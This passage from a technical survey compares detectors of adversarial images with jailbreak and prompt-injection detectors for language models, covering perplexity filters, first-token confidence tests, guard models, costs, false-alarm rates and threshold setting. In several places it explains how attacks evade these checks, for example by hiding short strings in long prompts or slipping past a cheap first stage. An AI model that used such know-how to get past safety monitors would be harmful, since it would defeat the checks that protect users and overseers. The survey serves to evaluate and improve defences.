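The compute saving is very large, and Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% on the traffic of one of its larger models. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture seems to account for little of the difference. The vulnerability rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. At the oldest design's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the newest would have produced about four discoveries, so finding one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

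A low average rate of extra refusals can also hide a high rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* that Anthropic had adjusted the classifiers guarding its model Claude Fable 5. In the company's tests, biology questions triggered a downgrade in service 85% less often after the change. Anthropic therefore considered most of the earlier interventions on such questions avoidable.

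### Perplexity

The oldest token-probability test for jailbreaks measures how predictable the prompt is. The perplexity of a text with n tokens x₁, …, xₙ is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. This is a logit test, since each p comes from the model's logits.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, and the perplexity is 0.004 to the power −1/4, or about 4. This means the average uncertainty per token was about the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. If each token in a random-looking string has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 10,000.

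Researchers proposed the test in 2023 because some automated attacks add such strings to a prompt. However, averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short string. Forty ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by ten random ones with a perplexity of 10,000, have an overall perplexity of only about 69. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tested computing perplexity separately for each short window of text. The paper described perplexity filtering alone as "heavy-handed".

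Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, not whether it asks for something harmful. A clear, grammatical request for a forbidden answer is as predictable as any other question, so it passes the test. Harmless text can also score very high. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-2, a small model, assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. Adding a second "d" to "good" raises the perplexity to 1,045, while changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises it only to 237.

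Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a perplexity filter can raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. Its experiments tested a related attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email to try to take control of the model. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text.

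### Confidence in the first token of the answer

Some newer tests examine the start of the model's answer. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) flag a prompt if the model's highest first-token probability is too low. This is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum-probability test, applied to the whole vocabulary instead of a list of image classes. Chen and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak pushes the model toward both answering and refusing, which lowers its confidence.

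To widen the gap, they put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, which raises confidence more on ordinary prompts than on jailbreaks. They also divide the logits by a temperature τ before applying the softmax, which can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. In their example, logits of (10, 9, 1) give a maximum probability of 0.73 at τ = 1, and logits of (10, 8, 8) give 0.79. At τ = 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58. A higher temperature increases the relative weight of tokens well below the top one, and those tokens hold more of the probability in the second set.

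The test needs no extra run of the model. In one timing experiment, answering a set of prompts took 394 seconds without a detector, 396 with this test and 412 with a perplexity test.

The table compares the two tests on prompts from AutoDAN, a program that generates readable jailbreaks. The models are open ones from 2023.

| Model | Perplexity FPR | Perplexity TPR | First-token FPR | First-token TPR |
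|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30% | 93% | 13% | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43% | 94% | 10% | 96% |
| Vicuna 7B | 39% | 93% | 23% | 68% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34% | 94% | 12% | 95% |
| Guanaco 7B | 38% | 78% | 19% | 82% |
| Guanaco 13B | 30% | 84% | 44% | 87% |

The first-token test is better on most models, but even at its lowest false positive rate it would reject one harmless prompt in ten. That is about 200 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 system, though the two rates come from different sets of harmless prompts.

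The test depends heavily on the added instruction. Without it, the AUC was 0.89 on Llama 2 7B but only 0.17 on Vicuna 7B, where jailbreaks made the model more confident than ordinary prompts did, so a defender could not copy the rule from one model to another.

Other methods use more information from the protected model, without a separate guard. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the probabilities of the first few answer tokens instead of just one token. *SelfGrader* (2026) bases its verdict on the logits of tokens that form an ordered scale.

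In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude write a short safety assessment of each conversation after it responds. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the stronger classifier's flags were the reference, the figures exclude any misuse that both missed. Anthropic uses these assessments to find misuse and improve its other classifiers.

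### Both kinds on the same attacks

Wang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter and several guard models against nine kinds of jailbreak on the open model Llama 3 8B. The table gives averages over the nine. Prompt Guard is a small classifier, while Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner are full language models trained to judge safety. GuardReasoner also writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

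| Guard | Stage of the check | Attacks the guard let through | Attacks that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | Before the answer | 95.8% | 23.9% |
| Prompt Guard | Before the answer | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard | Before the answer | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard | After the answer | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | Before the answer | 35.2% | 14.3% |
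| WildGuard | After the answer | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Before the answer | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner | After the answer | 14.1% | 14.1% |

The perplexity filter caught 38% of the attacks that use unreadable strings and none of the other eight kinds, so it gave the model no measurable protection. A second network did not guarantee much protection either, since Llama Guard stopped hardly any attacks that the model would not have refused by itself.

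The filter fails partly because of its threshold. Wang and colleagues set it at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. At this threshold, the filter had the lowest false positive rate of all the guards they tested, but it caught no AutoDAN prompts. Chen and colleagues also used perplexity and caught 78% to 94% of AutoDAN prompts, but they wrongly flagged 30% to 43% of harmless prompts. There may be no useful threshold in between.

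The filter also used about as much memory as Llama Guard, because Wang and colleagues computed the perplexity with a separate 7-billion-parameter model. A developer can avoid this extra memory use by taking the probabilities from the protected model. GuardReasoner gave the best protection but was among the slowest guards and used the most memory. The highest false positive rate was 22%, for a guard called SelfDefend, on harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful.

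Guard models have since improved on false alarms more clearly than on detection. In tests for *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts but caught between 49% and 100% of jailbreaks, depending on the type. The false alarm rate depends on what text the guard checks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Llama Guard on an agent that acts in a physical setting. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived, and 18.4% when it checked the agent's plans.

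### Which findings carry over from images

Fixed rules have the same weakness on language models. A threshold on perplexity catches attacks that make text unusual and misses the rest, much as a threshold on low confidence caught C&W images and missed PGD ones. The direction of the first-token test's signal also reverses between models, as the average logit's did between MNIST and ImageNet.

Adaptive testing also gave a familiar result. Attackers with full access reduced the first-token test to chance-level performance, while people attacking Anthropic's trained guards rarely succeeded. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the logit test, because the attack on it used the model's parameters. Anthropic told its first group of testers how the system was built, but they attacked it by sending prompts. These studies don't show how well the guards would withstand an attacker who could compute gradients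 through them.

They also don't show whether the guards are strong because they are second networks or because of their training, a question the verifier experiments raised for images. The probe's results suggest that training matters more. The probe has no network of its own beyond one weighted sum, yet after training on similar data it nearly matched a full guard model on recorded attacks. But those attacks were not aimed at the probe, and the image detectors that read inner layers also did well until they were attacked directly.

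The log-odds test has no tested equivalent for text. The closest method in the comparison by Wang and colleagues is SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the model's answers. With SmoothLLM, the average share of successful attacks rose from 23.7% to 30.3%. SmoothLLM doesn't measure shifts in the logits, so this result is little evidence of how well a test that does would work.

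Tramèr's theorem does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because it requires a limit on how far the altered input is from the original, and jailbreaks have no such limit. Researchers have not compared a first-token test with a modern guard classifier on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues included no trained guard model, and Wang and colleagues included no first-token test, so it is unknown whether the first-token test would catch anything that a good guard misses.

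## What each kind of detector costs and how often it raises false alarms

Guards for language models differ widely in how much computation they need and how many harmless prompts they refuse, and image detectors differ just as much. A plain logit test takes almost no computation to build or run, but adding noise makes it one of the slowest detectors to run. A second network needs the most computation during training. With either kind, false alarms far outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare.

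### Building and running a detector

The table gives each detector's computation on CIFAR-10 in passes, not counting the pass that produces the label. One pass means running an image once through a network of about the classifier's size.

| Detector | Attack examples for training | Training | Extra passes per input | After a change of classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability or energy | None | None | 0 | Reset the threshold |
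| Log-odds test, one noise source | Only for setting thresholds | Statistics from noisy training images | 256 | Recompute statistics and thresholds |
| Log-odds test, ten noise sources | Only for setting thresholds | The same, ten times over | 2,560 | Recompute statistics and thresholds |
| Network on noisy logits | 1,000 | A network with about 12,000 weights | 256 | Make new attacks and retrain |
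| Detector on inner layers | 45,000 | 20 epochs | A small branch | Make new attacks and retrain |
| Verifier | 500,000 | 20 epochs, seven attack steps per example | 1 | Reset thresholds and perhaps retrain |

Metzen and colleagues attacked each of 45,000 training images once and reused the results in every epoch, while Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked 25,000 images again in each of 20 epochs. Each step of their attack needs a gradient through both the classifier and the verifier, so by a rough count, training the verifier takes four to five times as much computing as training the classifier.

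The log-odds test needs no network training, but setting it up takes a lot of computation. Collecting its means and standard deviations from 50,000 training images, with 256 noisy copies of each, takes 12.8 million passes through the classifier for one noise source. The defender does this only once for each classifier. Checking each input then takes 257 passes, compared with one for the classifier alone, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of copies. Roth and colleagues made the test about ten times faster by keeping only the best noise setting and using fewer copies.

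The number of passes through a network can be a poor guide to a detector's running time. The verifier's method takes 0.359 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also makes a single pass but takes 120 milliseconds per image, over 300 times as long. Different hardware may explain some of the gap, but calculations after the pass can also take up most of a detector's running time.

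Running networks in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. In *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), the detector's auxiliary models run in parallel with the classifier, and the steps that follow add about 28.5% to the time per image.

A detector can also need more memory than the classifier if the classifier is small. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* has 1.5 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110 it protects, and another detector that relies on a large pretrained model has 11.9 times as many. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a version with 0.24 times the classifier's parameters lost less than 0.3 points of AUC against ordinary PGD.

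### Moving a detector to a new classifier

Companies replace their classifiers regularly, and a detector that reads the inner layers of the old one may not work on the new one. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured how badly such a detector fails after the classifier is replaced and tried to reuse part of the detector.

Their detector reads four inner layers and converts each layer's activity into a list of 128 numbers. It then computes how similar the four lists are to one another, and a small network uses the lists and their similarities to judge the image. For a new classifier, GraphRectify keeps the part that compares the lists and trains only the part that produces them. It also corrects each new list v using the list s that the old classifier produces for the same image:

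v′ = v + 0.1 · tanh( R(v, s) )

R is a small trained network. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each number by at most 0.1.

The tests covered three image datasets, three changes of classifier and four attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Without adaptation, the old detector had an average AUC of 0.299, worse than guessing. A detector trained from scratch on the new classifier reached 0.840, and GraphRectify reached 0.877. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch did better than GraphRectify, reaching 0.789 compared with 0.764.

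GraphRectify's advantage over retraining may partly reflect how little training the new detectors received. On CIFAR-10, each was trained on at most 12,800 images, even when 42,000 were available. GraphRectify also reused a component already trained on the old classifier. Longer retraining might close the gap, but the gap was widest on the SVHN house numbers, where both methods trained for six times as many epochs.

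GraphRectify also has to keep running the old classifier on every input, so a company that replaced its classifier to reduce computation would lose that benefit. Neither method produced a detector ready for use, since even GraphRectify was right only 71% of the time at the fixed threshold.

A logit test avoids most of this work. Tests based on maximum probability or energy need only a new threshold, which the defender can set without generating any attacks. The verifier falls in between. It uses the image rather than the classifier's inner layers, so it might still work if the classifier changes, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test this.

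### What an attack costs

Most of an attacker's computation goes to gradients. The noise-averaged attack of Roth and colleagues takes 20 steps and averages over 100 noisy copies at each, for a total of 2,000 gradients per image. Hosseini and colleagues used 50 steps, with ten noisy copies and the original at each step, or 550 gradients. The main attack on the verifier takes 80 steps through two networks, or 160 gradients.

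Computing a gradient takes roughly as long as three passes. At the verifier's speed of about 0.18 milliseconds per pass, 160 gradients take less than a tenth of a second and 2,000 take about one second. Even the most compute-intensive attack that Tramèr and colleagues describe is feasible. Against a classifier designed to make gradients useless, they averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps. By the same estimate, those two million gradients would take about 18 minutes per image.

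Noise therefore adds more computation for the defender than for the attacker. If a service receives a million images, 100 of them attacks, the log-odds test needs 256 million extra passes because it has to check every image. The attacker needs 200,000 gradients, equivalent to about 600,000 passes, so the defender does over 400 times as much computation. Doubling the number of noisy copies would double the defender's computation and at most double the attacker's. The attacker can also skip the noise, since logit matching got past the test 83% of the time without it.

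### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the same service uses a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%. The detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary images, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real is called the precision. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks,

precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

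The table applies this to three published pairs of rates, again with 100 attacks in a million inputs.

| Detector and attack | TPR | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test, PGD unaware of it | 99.1% | 0.2% | 99 | 2,000 | 21 |
| Detector on inner layers, C&W unaware of it | 81% | 28% | 81 | 279,972 | 3,457 |
| Verifier, PGD aimed at it | 38.8% | 5% | 39 | 49,995 | 1,290 |

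When attacks are this rare, lowering the FPR improves precision far more than raising the TPR. Raising the TPR from 99% to 100% catches one more attack, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 false alarms. Even then, only 9% of alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%.

Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it in network intrusion detection, according to Erbacher (2022) in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. Erbacher reports that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have an FPR of around one in a hundred, and that only a few reach one in a thousand.

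Test sets usually understate the proportion of alarms that would be false in real use, because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one.

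That figure also depends on what the ordinary inputs look like. When Abbasi and colleagues changed the share of harmless but difficult sessions, the detector's precision at the same 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A defender whose service has different users may therefore learn little from a single published FPR. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and describing how much work the false alarms would create.

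Nobody knows how common adversarial images are in ordinary traffic. The rate in NIST's phishing example, 100 in 4,600, comes from samples that a detector had already marked as uncertain. At that rate, a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 69%.

### Setting thresholds on ordinary inputs

*A Few Large Shifts* gives an exact rule for setting a threshold from ordinary inputs alone. Score n ordinary inputs that played no part in building the detector, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position k as the threshold, where

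k = ⌈ (n + 1)(1 − α) ⌉

α is the desired FPR, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and an α of 1%, k is 990. If a new ordinary input comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

This guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, so a threshold computed from one set can miss its target slightly. In one test with 5,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, the FPR on new images was 5.58%.

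The rule requires at least 99 ordinary inputs for a false positive rate of 1% and at least 9,999 for 0.01%. With exactly 9,999 inputs, the threshold for 0.01% is the highest score in the set, so a single unusual image could determine it.

A separate threshold for each predicted class spreads false alarms more evenly. Suppose cat and truck images are equally common, and a shared threshold flags 9% of unaltered cat images and 1% of unaltered truck images. The overall FPR is 5%, but people who upload cats get most of the false alarms. Setting both rates to 5% makes the threshold stricter for trucks, which helps catch altered images that the classifier labels "truck". It also makes the threshold more lenient for cats, which an informed attacker can exploit by altering images so that the classifier labels them "cat".

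A separate threshold for each class relies on fewer images than a shared one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far had 7,500 calibration images from CIFAR-10, or about 750 per class, and about 38 in each class scored above the threshold. If the classifier assigns fewer than 20 calibration images to a class, they use a shared threshold for that class instead.

The log-odds test flags an image if any of nine scores is too high. If each score had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm and the nine were independent, the overall FPR would be 8.6%. The defender therefore has to set the thresholds together to keep the overall rate down.

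### When ordinary inputs drift

The calibration rule stops working when ordinary inputs change, for example when users buy new cameras or start uploading pictures taken at night. If that raised the FPR from 1% to 5%, a million inputs would produce about 40,000 more false alarms, even without an attack or a fault in the detector.

*A Few Large Shifts* reports that a threshold set on the original images can flag too many ordinary images after a severe change in the images. Resetting the threshold on ordinary images from the new source brought the FPR back near the 5% target, to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five cases tested. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar correction for their batch test with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They reset the threshold so that at most 1%, 3% or 5% of the ordinary CIFAR-10.1 batches raised an alarm.

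Recalibrating requires the defender to know that the new inputs are harmless. A defender who sets thresholds from live traffic may include attacks by mistake, and an attacker could raise the threshold by sending many strange images.

Some of these extra alarms are useful. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) applies a detector to CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, blur and changes in brightness. Images that the classifier mislabeled because of the corruption had clearly different scores from unaffected images. A developer can therefore use a rise in alarms as a sign that the classifier is making more mistakes, even if nobody is attacking it.

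### A cheap test first and a second network after it

A defender can reduce the cost of a second network by running it only on inputs that a logit test has flagged, and rejecting an input only if both detectors flag it. The rates then multiply:

TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂

FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂

TPR₂ and FPR₂ are the second detector's rates on the inputs the first one flags. Suppose the logit test flags 95% of attacks and 10% of ordinary inputs, and the second network flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the ordinary inputs it receives. Together they have a TPR of 85.5% and an FPR of 0.5%. For the million inputs with 100 attacks, the second network runs about 100,000 times instead of a million, and the system raises about 5,000 false alarms. If the log-odds test ran second instead, only on flagged inputs, its average would fall from 256 extra passes per input to about 26.

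The real FPR would probably be higher, because different detectors often flag the same ordinary images. If the second network flagged 20% of the ordinary inputs it received, the combined FPR would be 2%.

These numbers greatly overstate how hard the system is for an informed attacker to evade. The attacker only has to pass the first test, because the second network never sees an input that the first test accepts. The energy test caught only 0.6% of the attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed at it, so a system that runs that test first would catch no more of them, even with a perfect second network. Tramèr and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of weakness, where evading one component defeats a complicated defence.

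The defender could instead reject an input if either detector flags it, so that an attacker has to get past both. But the second network would then have to check every input that the first test accepts, which removes most of the saving. False alarms would also be more frequent than with either detector alone. If the two detectors had FPRs of 10% and 5% and their mistakes were independent, the combined FPR would be 14.5%.

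Two stages work better when the first is hard to evade, as with the trained probe that screens exchanges for Anthropic's guard classifier. Another option is to send the second network a random sample of the inputs that pass the first test. If it checked 2% of those inputs and caught 39% of the attacks it checked, each attack that passed the first test would have a 0.8% chance of detection, and someone who got 100 attacks past that test would have about a 54% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

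### Rejecting, reviewing or logging

Rejecting flagged inputs stops an attack at once, but every false alarm affects a user. In the example with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, the service rejects 101 ordinary inputs for each attack it stops. This is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than 101 wrongful rejections. For the verifier under direct attack, the number of wrongful rejections per attack stopped is about 1,290. Rejection also lets attackers keep trying until an input gets through.

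Human review avoids most wrongful rejections. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system could ask a person to check someone's identity after an alarm, or that a partly autonomous system could hand control to a human. Reviewers only have to notice a wrong label, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog, even if the attacker's changes are invisible.

Reviewers' time limits how many alarms they can check. At 30 seconds each, the 10,098 alarms in the example would take 84 hours to review. The alarms at an FPR of 28% would take over 2,300 hours. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which concerns malicious computer commands, argues that analysts should sift through extra false alarms rather than risk missing real attacks. The same paper reports far more false positives than expected. Human review is also too slow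 for a car that has to respond to a road sign immediately.

Logging an alarm for later review takes the fewest resources of any response and doesn't interrupt anyone. Abbasi and colleagues study such a setting, in which a detector scores each agent session after it has ended. A high TPR then means that the defender finds out about most attacks, not that the system prevents them.

A log can also make a weak detector more useful, because the number of alarms an account sets off over time is better evidence than a single alarm. With the verifier at an FPR of 5%, an ordinary account that sends 100 images would set off about five alarms, and an account that sends 100 attacks would set off about 39. But an honest user with an unusual camera might also set off many alarms, and an attacker can spread the images over many accounts.
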